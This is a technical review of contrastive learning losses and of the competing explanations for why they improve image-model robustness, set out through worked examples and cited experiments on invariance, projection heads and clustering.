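# Why contrastive losses improve robustness: invariance and the rival explanations

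## What contrastive losses do and what robustness means here

A contrastive loss is a training objective for neural networks that compares inputs. It is low when the network gives related inputs similar internal descriptions and unrelated inputs different ones. The idea dates from at least the mid-2000s, and since about 2020 it has been one of the standard ways to train image models without labels. Networks trained this way often hold up better than ordinary classifiers on blurred images, on images from a new source, and after training on partly wrong labels. Researchers disagree about why. The most obvious explanation is invariance, meaning that the network no longer responds to changes that do not matter, so those changes cannot cause errors. There are several rival explanations, and telling them apart requires a careful description of the loss and clear definitions of robustness and invariance,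 two words whose meanings vary.

Most of the network is an encoder, which turns an input such as a photograph into a vector of numbers called the representation. In ResNet-50, an image network common in this literature, the vector has 2,048 entries. A classifier, often a single linear layer, then assigns a class from that vector. To test what a representation contains, researchers commonly freeze the encoder and train a new linear layer, called a linear probe, on its output. If the probe can tell dog breeds apart, the representation contains information about breed in a form that a simple classifier can use.

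### From pairs to a loss

Two inputs that the loss treats as related form a positive pair, and two that it treats as unrelated form a negative pair. Labels can determine which inputs are related, but often there are none. Positive pairs then come from augmentation, in which a program makes two randomly altered versions of the same photograph. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, used random crops, colour distortion and blur in a method called SimCLR. The choice of alterations affects what the network learns. They found that two crops of one photograph usually share a colour distribution, so if cropping is the only alteration, a network can match them by colour without detecting the object.

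An early form of the loss works on one pair at a time. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, took the Euclidean distance $D$ between two representations and defined

$$L = (1-Y)\,\tfrac{1}{2}D^2 + Y\,\tfrac{1}{2}\{\max(0,\, m-D)\}^2,$$

where $Y$ is 0 for a positive pair and 1 for a negative pair, and $m$ is a margin that the experimenter chooses. A positive pair costs more the further apart it lies. A negative pair costs something only while it is closer than the margin: with $m = 1$, two unrelated images at distance 0.5 add 0.125 to the loss, and two at distance 1.2 add nothing. The term for negative pairs is indispensable. Without it, the network could bring the loss to zero by giving every input the same vector, a failure known as collapse.

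One of their experiments shows how directly the choice of pairs determines what the representation ignores. They took handwritten 4s and 9s and added copies shifted sideways by three or six pixels. When they paired each image only with its nearest neighbours in pixel space, the network sorted the digits into five clusters, one for each horizontal position. When they also paired images with shifted copies, these clusters disappeared, and the shifted versions of each character landed close together.

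The most common contrastive loss today, InfoNCE, sets one positive against many negatives at once. It comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who framed the task as classification: given one input, pick its true partner out of a set of candidates. Write $u$ for the representation of the given input (the anchor), $v_0$ for that of its positive, and $v_1,\ldots,v_K$ for those of the negatives. In the form that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) uses, the loss for one anchor is

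$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau} + e^{s_1/\tau} + \cdots + e^{s_K/\tau}}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between $u$ and $v_i$, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

Suppose the positive has similarity 0.9 to the anchor, two negatives have 0.2 and 0.1, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and exponentiating gives about 6.05, 1.49 and 1.22. The positive's share of the total is 6.05/8.76, or 0.69, so the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37. With the same similarities, the loss is 0.67 at a temperature of 1 and roughly 0.001 at 0.1, where training has almost nothing left to correct. A collapsed encoder would make every similarity 1, so the positive's share would be one third and the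 loss would be log 3, about 1.10, at any temperature. InfoNCE therefore penalises collapse without needing a margin.

The loss pushes each negative away from the anchor in proportion to its share of the total (0.17 and 0.14 in the example), so the nearest negative gets the strongest push. Chen and colleagues found that this weighting helped. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a linear probe reached 63.9% accuracy with a loss of this form. It reached 57.5% with a margin-based loss, even with an added procedure for selecting difficult negatives.

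In SimCLR, the negatives are the other images in the batch. A batch of $N$ photographs yields $2N$ augmented views, and each view has one positive and $2(N-1)$ negatives. The default batch of 4,096 ImageNet photographs contains about four per class, so each view has a handful of negatives from its own class, and the loss pushes apart some pairs that a classifier should group together. It is a little surprising that useful classes still emerge, and several of the rival explanations start from that puzzle.

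Why InfoNCE works was already an open question before anyone linked it to robustness. Van den Oord and colleagues proved that minimising the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the paired inputs, which measures how much knowing one input reduces uncertainty about the other. Chen and colleagues were unsure whether this or the specific form of the loss explains the success of contrastive methods. Some related methods use no negatives. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, call them non-contrastive and explain that they avoid collapse by other means, such as a penalty that keeps the entries of the representation varied and uncorrelated.

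### Four uses of such losses

SimCLR pre-trains an encoder on pairs alone, without labels. Labels come in only afterwards, to fit a classifier on top of the encoder or to fine-tune the whole network. The largest SimCLR model scored 76.5% on ImageNet under a linear probe, matching a ResNet-50 trained on labels from the start.

In other papers, the contrastive loss is one term in a sum. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, minimise $L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{contrastive}}$, an ordinary classification loss plus a weighted contrastive one. Their positive pairs consist of one image under two different corruptions, so the contrastive term directly penalises any trace of the corruption in the representation. The two terms can also compete, since a large $\lambda$ lowers accuracy on the familiar data. Kim, Glasner and colleagues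 (2021), in *Balancing Robustness and Sensitivity using Feature Contrastive Learning*, also add a contrastive term to a classification loss, but partly to keep the network sensitive to some changes. They make positives by adding noise to the pixels that hardly affect the classification loss, and negatives by adding noise to the pixels that affect it most, so the network has to stay sensitive to those pixels.

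In supervised contrastive training, labels choose the pairs. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, treat every image in the batch with the anchor's label as a positive:

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)},$$

where the $z$'s are vectors of length one, $P(i)$ is the set of other views that share the label of view $i$, and $A(i)$ is the set of all other views. The placing of the average matters more than one would guess. Outside the logarithm, as here, it gave 78.7% on ImageNet; inside, 67.4%. After this stage they freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier. The pull now acts between different photographs of different dogs, which no crop or colour shift could turn into one another, and so the loss favours a much broader sort of sameness than SimCLR's does.

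A pair can also combine two kinds of data, which *Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) includes in its general framework. In image–text training, a photograph and its caption form the positive pair, and the captions of other photographs serve as negatives. OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known model of this type. The caption of a blurry photograph of a dog will mention the dog but seldom the blur, so training on such pairs may favour content over image conditions. But these models also train on far larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, so it is hard to say what the loss contributes to robustness.

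### Robust to what change

Robustness means keeping one's accuracy when something changes, and the something varies from paper to paper.

Robustness studies often change image quality between training and testing. ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark, applies corruptions such as blur and noise to ImageNet's test pictures, and Khosla and colleagues report that supervised contrastive training improves results on it. Other studies change the domain, a set of inputs that share a style or condition, for example by training on photographs and testing on sketches. In domain adaptation, unlabelled sketches are available during training, and a contrastive loss can use them. In domain generalisation, no sketches are available, so anything that carries over to them must be learned from the training domains. A mechanism that depends on seeing the new domain during training could therefore explain gains in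 adaptation but not in generalisation.

A third type of test uses new combinations of familiar corruptions. Mason and colleagues train models on clean images and on images with one of six corruptions, then test them on 160 combinations of those corruptions.

Label noise differs from the rest of this family because the images are unchanged but some training labels are wrong. Khosla and colleagues list sensitivity to noisy labels among the known weaknesses of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Invariance to blur has no obvious bearing on that weakness. Pre-training without labels might help simply because the encoder is never trained on the wrong ones, whereas in supervised contrastive training a wrong label creates wrong pairs.

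Another kind of robustness is resistance to adversarial perturbations, tiny changes that an attacker computes to make the network err. This resistance does not guarantee the other kinds. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained against adversarial attacks were no more robust than standard models to common corruptions, and the converse held too. Evidence about one kind of robustness should therefore not count as evidence about another unless someone has checked that the two are linked.

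All of these compare accuracies, and most concern out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy under conditions that the labelled training data did not cover. A better classifier tends to score higher under all conditions, so some studies instead report effective robustness, the part of out-of-distribution accuracy that a model's ordinary test score does not predict.

### Invariant to what

A representation is invariant to a feature of the input if changing that feature does not change the vector. A claim of invariance is incomplete unless it specifies the feature, and people debating contrastive losses often conflate three possibilities.

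Invariance can mean three things for an encoder that is pre-trained with crops and colour shifts, then trained to recognise animals in photographs and sketches, and finally used in a roadside camera in fog. The encoder may well be invariant to the augmentations, because the positive pairs trained it to be. Invariance to the differences between training domains would also require it to give a photographed horse and a drawn horse the same vector, which the augmentations don't ensure because no colour shift turns a photograph into a drawing. Even an encoder with both of these invariances may place a horse in fog far from a horse in clear air. It would then lack invariance to the test conditions, the only one of the three that bears directly on accuracy in deployment.

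Much work on domain generalisation encourages invariance across the training domains in the hope that it will extend to new ones. Mason and colleagues object that this assumes the training domains are a fair sample of future domains, which they consider about as doubtful as the older assumption that training and test data come from one distribution. Their own study scores invariance across single corruptions separately from invariance on combinations. Few papers make this distinction, and a reported "increase in invariance" can mean any of the three.

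More invariance is not always better. A constant representation, which maps every input to the same vector, is perfectly invariant but useless, because no classifier placed on top can tell a horse from a lorry. Less extreme invariance can also do harm, because which changes are irrelevant depends on the task and sometimes on the image. Kim and colleagues built a set of digit images in which some have a second, small digit in a corner. The small digit does not affect the image's class when the main digit is between 5 and 9, but changes it when the main digit is between 0 and 4. An encoder invariant to the corner would work for main digits from 5 to 9 but confuse classes among the rest.

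### The layer that training throws away

Many methods apply the loss to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which sits on top of the encoder and is removed after training. In SimCLR, the head has one hidden layer and usually outputs 128 numbers. Chen and colleagues found that a linear classifier on ImageNet was more than ten percentage points more accurate when it used the vector before the head rather than the vector after it.

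They suspected that the head discards information about the augmentations and that the encoder keeps it. To test this, they trained small networks to predict from either vector which transformation an image had undergone. They added rotation, noise and an edge filter to the usual training augmentations, and gave the two vectors the same number of dimensions.

| Distinction to predict | Chance | Before the head | After the head |
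|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

Rotation is the clearest case. It can be recovered for two images out of three before the head, in the representation that people go on to use, but it is practically unrecoverable after the head. The network therefore looks invariant to rotation when measured at the loss, but not when measured in the representation. In the colour row, even the head's output still reveals whether colour has been removed, so augmentation does not guarantee invariance even where the loss applies.

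Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, gives an example of why it is useful for the encoder to keep information that the projection head discards. An encoder made fully invariant to colour would work badly for telling cat breeds apart by coat colour. In his account, the head provides the invariance that the loss requires, so the encoder doesn't have to become fully invariant itself.

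Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, analyse a simplified model whose encoder and projection head are each one linear layer. Training gives each input feature a weight, and the weight after the head is the square of the weight before it. Two features with weights 0.9 and 0.3 before the head would have weights 0.81 and 0.09 after it, so a threefold difference becomes ninefold. The encoder's output therefore weights features more evenly than the head's, which helps when a later task needs a feature that the augmentations disrupted. With non-linear layers the two outputs can differ more, and the encoder can hold features that are absent after the head. Xue and colleagues also report that adding and then removing a head improved robustness to natural shifts in ImageNet images under ordinary supervised training. This result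 is hard to reconcile with the view that robustness comes from the invariance the contrastive loss enforces.

Mason and colleagues avoid this complication by applying their contrastive term to the output of the network's penultimate layer, the same vector the classifier uses.

### The disagreement

In discussing their results, Mason and colleagues note that researchers have not settled whether the contrastive loss improves performance by increasing invariance or by other mechanisms. They cite Akira Sakai and colleagues (2022), who argue for invariance, and Kendrick Shen and colleagues (2022), who argue for a different explanation.

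On the invariance account, the encoder stops encoding irrelevant changes, so the classifier never has to deal with them. Shen and colleagues hold that the representation can still encode the domain, provided it does so in directions separate from those that encode the class. A third explanation is that inputs of the same class cluster together even without labels, an effect that Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun describe in their review. Others attribute robustness to the repulsion between negatives, which preserves variety within a class that an ordinary classifier would lose. A more ambitious explanation is that the loss recovers the factors that generated the data, such as shape, position and lighting, perhaps with help from the encoder's architecture. For image–text models in particular, the gain may come from the training data and have little to do with the loss.

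## Increased invariance as the explanation

The idea that invariance makes recognition robust predates today's contrastive methods. Researchers in neuroscience and computer vision have argued for decades that a brain or a network can recognise an object in a new view if some of its units respond to the object regardless of the view. The invariance account of contrastive losses adds that the loss produces such units.

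Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, imagine a network that learns to name car models from photographs showing the Ford Thunderbird only from the front and the Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side. The network must then name a Thunderbird photographed from the side. Suppose that one neuron, a unit near the network's output, gives about 0.8 for Thunderbirds and 0.1 for other cars. The classifier on top has learned from front views to treat a high value as a sign of a Thunderbird. If the neuron still gives 0.8 for the side view, the classifier will be right, because its input has not changed. If the neuron drops to 0.1, the classifier will probably be wrong, however well it did on front views.

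A contrastive loss acts earlier, by pulling together the vectors of one object under different conditions. Two vectors coincide only if every neuron gives the same value for both, so the loss reduces each neuron's sensitivity to the condition. The classifier then learns from values that hardly depend on the condition, and in a new condition it receives values similar to those it was trained on. Theorems about separating content from style prove, for idealised data, a version of the claim that the loss reduces sensitivity to the condition.

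The argument also assumes that invariance learned from some cars carries over to others. The loss acts only on pairs from the training set, so if that set has no side view of a Thunderbird, any invariance for that car has to come from other cars that appeared from both angles. The two-car example has no such cars, and a network could just as well learn that every side view is a Lancer. Most of the evidence for the invariance account concerns this transfer.

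### Scoring a single neuron

Madan and colleagues measure invariance one neuron at a time. Let $a_{ij}$ be a neuron's average activation over all images of category $i$ from viewpoint $j$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With $N$ categories and $N$ viewpoints, these averages fill an $N \times N$ grid. The neuron's preferred category, $i^*$, is the row with the highest total. Write $\hat a$ for the average of that row and $\bar a$ for the average of all the other rows. The selectivity score $S$ and the invariance score $I$ are then

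$$S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad I = 1 - \left(\max_j a_{i^*j} - \min_j a_{i^*j}\right).$$

Selectivity ($S$) is high when the neuron responds much more to its preferred category than to other categories. Invariance ($I$) is high when its response to the preferred category varies little across viewpoints. The combined score is their geometric mean, $\sqrt{S\,I}$.

In an example with three car models and three viewpoints, one neuron averages 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the Thunderbird from the three viewpoints, and 0.2 for the other two cars from every viewpoint. Its selectivity is (0.8 − 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6 and its invariance is 1 − (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.8. Its combined score is the square root of their product, √0.48, or about 0.69. Another neuron averages 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 for the Thunderbird and 0.1 for the other cars. It is more selective, at 0.75, but it barely responds to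 the Thunderbird from the last viewpoint, so its invariance is only 0.2 and its combined score is 0.39. A neuron that gives 0.5 for every image is perfectly invariant, but its selectivity is zero. Because the two scores are multiplied, its combined score is also zero, so constant neurons don't count as evidence of invariance.

The grid includes the combinations held out of training, so a neuron with a high score must respond to its category in those combinations too, which is much of what accurate classification requires. If the neuron is just below the classifier, a correlation between score and accuracy is not very surprising.

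The scores also measure the invariance of individual neurons, not the whole vector. Madan and colleagues trained some networks to predict both the car model and the viewpoint. In the last shared layer, about half the neurons became selective for category and half for viewpoint. The category neurons can be highly invariant to viewpoint while the viewpoint is still easy to read from the vector as a whole. A rise in the score is therefore compatible with the rival view that the representation keeps information about the domain in separate directions.

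Madan and colleagues used these scores to study the effect of diversity in the training data, without a contrastive loss. They kept the number of training images fixed while increasing the number of category–viewpoint combinations. Accuracy on held-out combinations rose substantially and the neurons' combined scores rose with it, while accuracy on familiar combinations fell somewhat. Networks trained separately for category and viewpoint also beat shared networks by a wide margin on held-out combinations, and their neurons scored higher. In a later thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Madan states outright that diverse data produces invariant representations and that these improve generalisation. But diversity might raise both the scores and the accuracy without one causing the other.

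### Three ways to improve accuracy on unseen combinations

In *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations*, Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2022) went further by changing how they trained the network. The team, which includes several of Madan's co-authors, used four image collections, each with a set of object categories and a set of conditions.

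| Dataset | Categories | Conditions | Training images | Share of combinations in training (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Positions | 9 handwritten digits | 9 positions in a grid | 54,000 | 2/9, 4/9, 8/9 |
| iLab-Orientations | 6 kinds of toy vehicle | 6 orientations | 18,000 | 2/6, 3/6, 5/6 |
| CarsCG-Orientations | 10 computer-rendered car models | 10 orientations | 3,400 | 2/10, 5/10, 9/10 |
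| MiscGoods-Illuminations | 5 objects, such as a cup and a stuffed whale | 5 kinds of lighting | 800 | 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 |

The training set contains only some of the possible combinations of category and condition, but every category and every condition appears at least once. The test uses the remaining combinations. The network may never have seen a cup under a red spotlight, for example, but it has been trained on another object under one. This is an easier test than giving foggy images to an encoder that has never processed one, and success is only weak evidence of how the network would handle entirely new conditions.

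Unseen combinations are still hard for an ordinary network. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, lost 20 to 70 percentage points on them when the training set covered few combinations. Even at the highest coverage, it lost more than 10 points on the rendered cars and on the lighting dataset.

Sakai and colleagues tried three remedies separately. One was to train for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100. Accuracy on familiar combinations levelled off within the first 100 passes, but accuracy on unseen ones often kept rising slowly afterwards.

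Another remedy was to tune batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer by their mean and spread. The network keeps running averages of both for use at test time, and a setting called momentum controls how slowly these averages change. The default of 0.99 was too high in almost every case. The running averages are usually not used in training, so changing the momentum does not alter the learned weights and affects only how the trained network processes test images.

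The remaining remedy, the invariance loss, is the one that resembles contrastive training. For a training image $x$ and another training image $x'$ drawn at random from the same category, the total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\lVert g(x) - g(x')\rVert_2,$$

where $g$ gives the activations of the 512 neurons just below the classifier and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. As Sakai and colleagues point out, the added term matches what Hadsell and colleagues' loss does with positive pairs. It needs no counterpart for negative pairs, because the classification loss already prevents collapse.

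The three remedies helped in most cases, but more on some datasets than others. On the rendered cars and the lighting dataset, all three raised accuracy on unseen combinations at almost every level of coverage. On the lighting dataset at medium coverage, the invariance loss raised it by about 20 points. All three remedies also helped on MNIST-Positions at medium coverage. Gains on the toy vehicles were smaller, but all three still beat the baseline at high coverage. The largest gain on any dataset, 22.2 points, came from longer training at high coverage, without any added loss.

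Before the five trials behind these comparisons, Sakai and colleagues ran a separate trial to choose settings such as the learning rate. The best accuracies from that trial, in per cent on unseen combinations, allow a comparison between tuned momentum and the invariance loss:

| Dataset | Low coverage: momentum / invariance loss | Medium coverage: momentum / invariance loss | High coverage: momentum / invariance loss |
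|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Positions | 17.8 / 47.4 | 87.4 / 99.2 | 99.7 / 99.8 |
| iLab-Orientations | 65.1 / 69.8 | 78.6 / 80.5 | 93.1 / 95.4 |
| CarsCG-Orientations | 32.2 / 38.9 | 60.8 / 63.3 | 85.0 / 92.4 |
| MiscGoods-Illuminations | 32.3 / 46.3 | 57.6 / 74.0 | 67.5 / 81.5 |

The invariance loss scores highest in every cell, but these are best-case results. Its largest lead, on MNIST-Positions at low coverage, depends on one lucky setting, since the next-best setting scored 15 points lower. The search also tried 100 settings for the invariance loss, compared with 25 for momentum and 5 for the baseline. It selected settings by their accuracy on unseen combinations, which a practitioner facing a truly new condition could not measure.

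Coverage matters far more than the choice of remedy. On the rendered cars, going from low to high coverage adds more than 50 points with either remedy, while the invariance loss beats tuned momentum by 2 to 7 points.

A further comparison on the rendered cars used a different network (WideResNet) and included the baseline. The invariance loss raised median accuracy from 25.4% to 30.9% at low coverage, from 66.9% to 69.8% at medium and from 75.9% to 79.9% at high. Longer training raised it more, to 34.0%, 71.5% and 80.9%. Results varied a lot between trials. At medium coverage, the five runs with the invariance loss ranged from 25.5% to 74.1%. Sakai and colleagues also tested PGI, an existing method that encourages invariance between automatically chosen groups of images within a category. At low coverage it scored 24.6%, slightly below the baseline. So adding a term that encourages invariance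 does not guarantee a gain, and much seems to depend on which images the term compares.

In seven of the twelve settings (four datasets at three levels of coverage), a network with all three remedies did worse than one with none. Sakai and colleagues conclude that the remedies interfere with one another. If each worked simply by making neurons more invariant, one would expect combining them to at least do no harm.

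### What happened to the neurons

Sakai and colleagues then computed the combined selectivity and invariance score for the neurons just below the classifier. They summarised the layer by the upper 20th percentile of the scores, reasoning that not every neuron has to be selective and invariant for the network to generalise. This summary had a correlation of 0.891 with accuracy on unseen combinations across all datasets, levels of coverage and training methods.

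That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it pools very different cases. Madan and colleagues had already found that better coverage raises both the scores and the accuracy, so a pooled correlation would appear even if no remedy worked through invariance. Sakai and colleagues also ran a more demanding check of whether accuracy improves in the same settings in which a remedy raises the score.

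| Remedy | Accuracy rose | Score rose | Accuracy rose where score rose | Accuracy rose where score did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Tuned momentum | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Invariance loss | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 29 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 23 of 26 | 6 of 10 |

The row for the invariance loss is the best evidence in the study for the invariance account. The loss directly penalises differences in activation, the score usually rose, and whenever it did, accuracy rose too. The other rows support the account less clearly. Longer training, the remedy that produced the largest gain, improved accuracy in four of the six settings where the score did not rise.

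Overall, accuracy improved in 88% of settings with a higher score and in 60% of settings without one. The difference is in the direction the invariance explanation predicts, but the second group has only ten cases. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08, and it assumes the 36 cases are independent, although they share datasets and baselines. Sakai and colleagues describe rises in the score as preceding gains in accuracy, but their counts compare finished networks, so they cannot show which came first.

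For the cases that did not fit, Sakai and colleagues suggest that another mechanism may improve generalisation without selective and invariant neurons, or that such neurons may have emerged in a form the score fails to capture. Both seem plausible. The score is computed for one neuron at a time, so it could miss an invariant direction spread over many neurons that are not invariant individually.

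### Invariance to orientation or tighter classes

Experiments with the invariance loss isolate the pulling half of a contrastive loss better than most, because the loss has no negative pairs and the main experiments used no augmentation. The gains show that pulling alone can improve accuracy on unseen combinations, provided that something else keeps the categories apart, which here is the classification loss. SimCLR has to rely on negatives for this, so the result doesn't carry over directly to pre-training without labels.

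The problem is that $x'$ is a random image of the same category, so the two images may differ in any respect. Two pictures of the same rendered car can differ in orientation, but also in body colour, camera height, location and time of day, and the loss penalises the effects of all these differences at once. At zero loss, all images of a category would map to the same point. The representation would then be perfectly invariant to orientation within each category, but its classes would also form perfectly tight clusters.

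At low coverage, each car appears in the training set from only two of the ten orientations, so about half of all random pairs show it from the same orientation. Pulling these pairs together cannot directly reduce sensitivity to orientation, but it still tightens the cluster.

Under the clustering explanation, accuracy improves because the classes lie far enough apart for a classifier to tolerate some movement within each one. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.8 for Thunderbirds from familiar angles and 0.6 from an unfamiliar one. If it outputs 0.1 for Lancers, a classifier that draws its line halfway between the familiar values, at 0.45, still classifies the unfamiliar view correctly. If it outputs 0.5 for Lancers, the line lies at 0.65 and the classifier gets that view wrong. The neuron is equally sensitive to viewpoint in both cases, and only the gap between the categories differs.

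The combined score cannot show whether increased invariance is the explanation, because it includes both selectivity and invariance. A wider gap between categories raises selectivity. Tightening a cluster raises invariance almost automatically, whatever caused the tightening. For example, if activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for one category all move halfway towards their average, the invariance score rises from 0.8 to 0.9. When Sakai and colleagues plotted the representations of the rendered cars in two dimensions, all three remedies had made the clusters more concentrated. They read this as consistent with greater invariance, but the clustering explanation predicts it equally well.

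The rendered cars would allow a sharper test, because the dataset's makers controlled colour, location and other factors separately. One network could train on pairs that show the same car, in the same colour and place, from two orientations. Another could train on pairs that share an orientation and differ in everything else. Both losses would tighten the clusters, but only the first would directly penalise sensitivity to orientation. The first network should do much better than the second on unseen combinations if invariance explains the gains, and about as well if tighter clusters explain them. Sakai and colleagues did not run this comparison. Mason and colleagues later used the same scores on combinations of corruptions, and came closer to this test by pairing versions of the same image under two corruptions.

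### Does invariance carry over from other categories?

Some of the same researchers had earlier tested the assumption that invariance learned on some categories extends to others. In *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (2020), Zaidi, Boix and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on both unaltered and transformed (for example, blurred) images of some categories, but only unaltered images of the rest. They then measured accuracy on transformed images from both groups. An invariant network should recognise a blurred face even if it was trained only on sharp pictures of that person, because it has learned to disregard blur on other people.

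Zaidi and colleagues used FaceScrub, which has more than 50,000 pictures of 388 people, with twelve transformations, and ImageNet with four. As more categories were transformed in training, accuracy also rose on transformed images from the other categories. On FaceScrub, accuracy for blur-like filters and noise rose in proportion to the number of transformed categories. On ImageNet, accuracy rose quickly at first and then more slowly. They suspect that faces are similar enough for the learning to transfer more evenly.

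When only a few categories appeared transformed in training, the networks were close to 100% accurate on transformed images of those categories but tended to mistake transformed images of other categories for them. Apparently they had learned to use the transformation as a clue to the category. For example, if only three people ever appear blurred, a blurred face must be one of the three. Such a network is very robust on the categories it trained on in both forms because it is sensitive to blur.

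Zaidi and colleagues measured invariance image by image. If $f(x)$ is a neuron's rescaled activation for an image and $f(T(x))$ its activation for the transformed version, the measure is

$$h(x) = 1 - \left|\frac{f(T(x)) - f(x)}{f(T(x)) + f(x)}\right|,$$

which is 1 if the two activations are equal and 0 if one of them is zero. Unlike the score of Madan and colleagues, it depends on relative change. A drop from 0.2 to 0.1 gives 0.67 here, whereas a range of 0.1 would still give 0.9 on the other score. They averaged the measure only over images that activate the neuron, since a neuron that stays silent throughout is invariant but contributes nothing. To check that they had chosen the right neurons, they switched off the inactive ones, 80 to 90% of the layer for any given image, and accuracy fell by less than one per cent overall.

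Average invariance tracked accuracy on the categories that had never appeared transformed in training, but not on those that had. This supports the invariance account only for new combinations of category and transformation. A network can do well on conditions it trained on for every category without becoming invariant to them, perhaps because some neurons handle blurred images and others sharp ones. A contrastively trained network's good accuracy on its own training augmentations is therefore weak evidence that invariance is responsible.

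Increased invariance explains robustness to geometric transformations less well. Networks trained on rotated faces learned to recognise them, but invariance remained low and the ability barely transferred to other categories, where accuracy rose by only a few percentage points for rotations of 90 and 180 degrees. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that invariance to rotation is harder to learn because rotation moves all the parts of a face, whereas blur and colour changes leave them in place. They do not establish what produces the robustness to rotation.

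*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to tell apart 50 objects of one type, such as aeroplanes. The training images showed between 10 and 40 of these objects in every orientation and the rest only in a narrow band of orientations. The total number of images stayed the same. As more objects were shown in every orientation, the networks became better at recognising the remaining objects in unfamiliar orientations. But they improved only on orientations equivalent to rotating a familiar picture in its own plane, like turning a photograph on a table. The result held for four network designs, including a transformer.

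Cooper and colleagues built a model to predict which orientations benefit. It uses three factors: how small a rotation separates the new orientation from a familiar one, how close that rotation is to the plane of the picture, and how similar the object's outlines are. The plane matters because rotating an object out of it changes which parts are visible. Turning a photograph of an aeroplane hides nothing, but rotating the aeroplane itself from a top view to a front view hides some parts and reveals others.

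This seems to conflict with the near-failure of transfer for rotated faces, which were also rotated in the picture plane, but the training data may explain the difference. Cooper and colleagues showed the fully seen objects at every angle, while Zaidi and colleagues used only one fixed rotation per network. Neither study tested this explanation.

Cooper and colleagues propose that transfer depends on neurons tuned to features that familiar and unfamiliar objects share. For example, a neuron that responds to tail fins at any angle on aeroplanes the network has seen from every angle will also do so on an aeroplane it has seen from only a few, as long as the fin looks similar. If this proposal is right, the invariance that a contrastive loss builds from pairs of familiar objects should extend to a new object only as far as the new object shares their features.

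## What happens when contrastive training is pushed towards more invariance

If invariance makes contrastive networks robust, training them to be more invariant should make them more robust. Several groups have modified a contrastive loss with that aim, and most report better accuracy under shifted conditions. Such a gain supports the invariance account only if measurements show that invariance rose and the change did nothing else that could improve accuracy. Sakai and colleagues' invariance loss fails the second condition because it also made the examples within each class cluster more tightly.

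### Slowing the response to colour

The projection head can supply the invariance that InfoNCE rewards, so *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (Foster, Pukdee and Rainforth, 2020) added a penalty on the encoder's own output.

The penalty relies on the fact that changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue each have a numerical setting, so one can compute how fast the representation moves as a setting changes. Let $\alpha$ be the settings applied to an image, $\alpha'$ another random draw of settings, and $F$ the component of the representation, scaled to length one, along a random direction. The added term is

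$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\nabla_\alpha F\cdot(\alpha'-\alpha)\right)^2\right],$$

where the product inside the brackets estimates how far $F$ would move if the settings changed from $\alpha$ to $\alpha'$. If $F$ moves by 0.5 per unit of brightness and the new setting is 0.2 brighter, the estimate is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.01 times $\lambda$. Halving the sensitivity cuts the penalty to a quarter. Crops and flips stay outside the penalty.

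Foster and colleagues checked that the penalty increased invariance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the variance of the representation under random colour changes fell sharply. They also used linear regression to predict the colour settings from the representation. The squared error was 0.0353 after standard training and 0.0415 after training with the penalty, compared with 0.0408 for guessing the average. The penalty removed the colour information that a linear model could recover, but there was little to remove, because the regression on the standard encoder explained only about 13% of the variation in the colour settings.

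The penalised encoder was more accurate both on test images with more extreme colour changes than the training images and on unaltered images. The penalty was added to MoCo, a contrastive method that keeps a queue of earlier representations to use as negatives. On CIFAR-100, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 52.3% to 54.1% and a ResNet-50's from 57.9% to 58.9%.

This study comes closest to meeting both conditions. Its baseline differs only in the penalty, and it measures invariance to the same changes that the test uses, in the same vector that the classifier uses. But the shifted tests altered only colour or other factors that the penalty already covered. The results support the claim that more invariance to a change helps with stronger versions of that change, which is much narrower than the claim that invariance explains robustness to new conditions.

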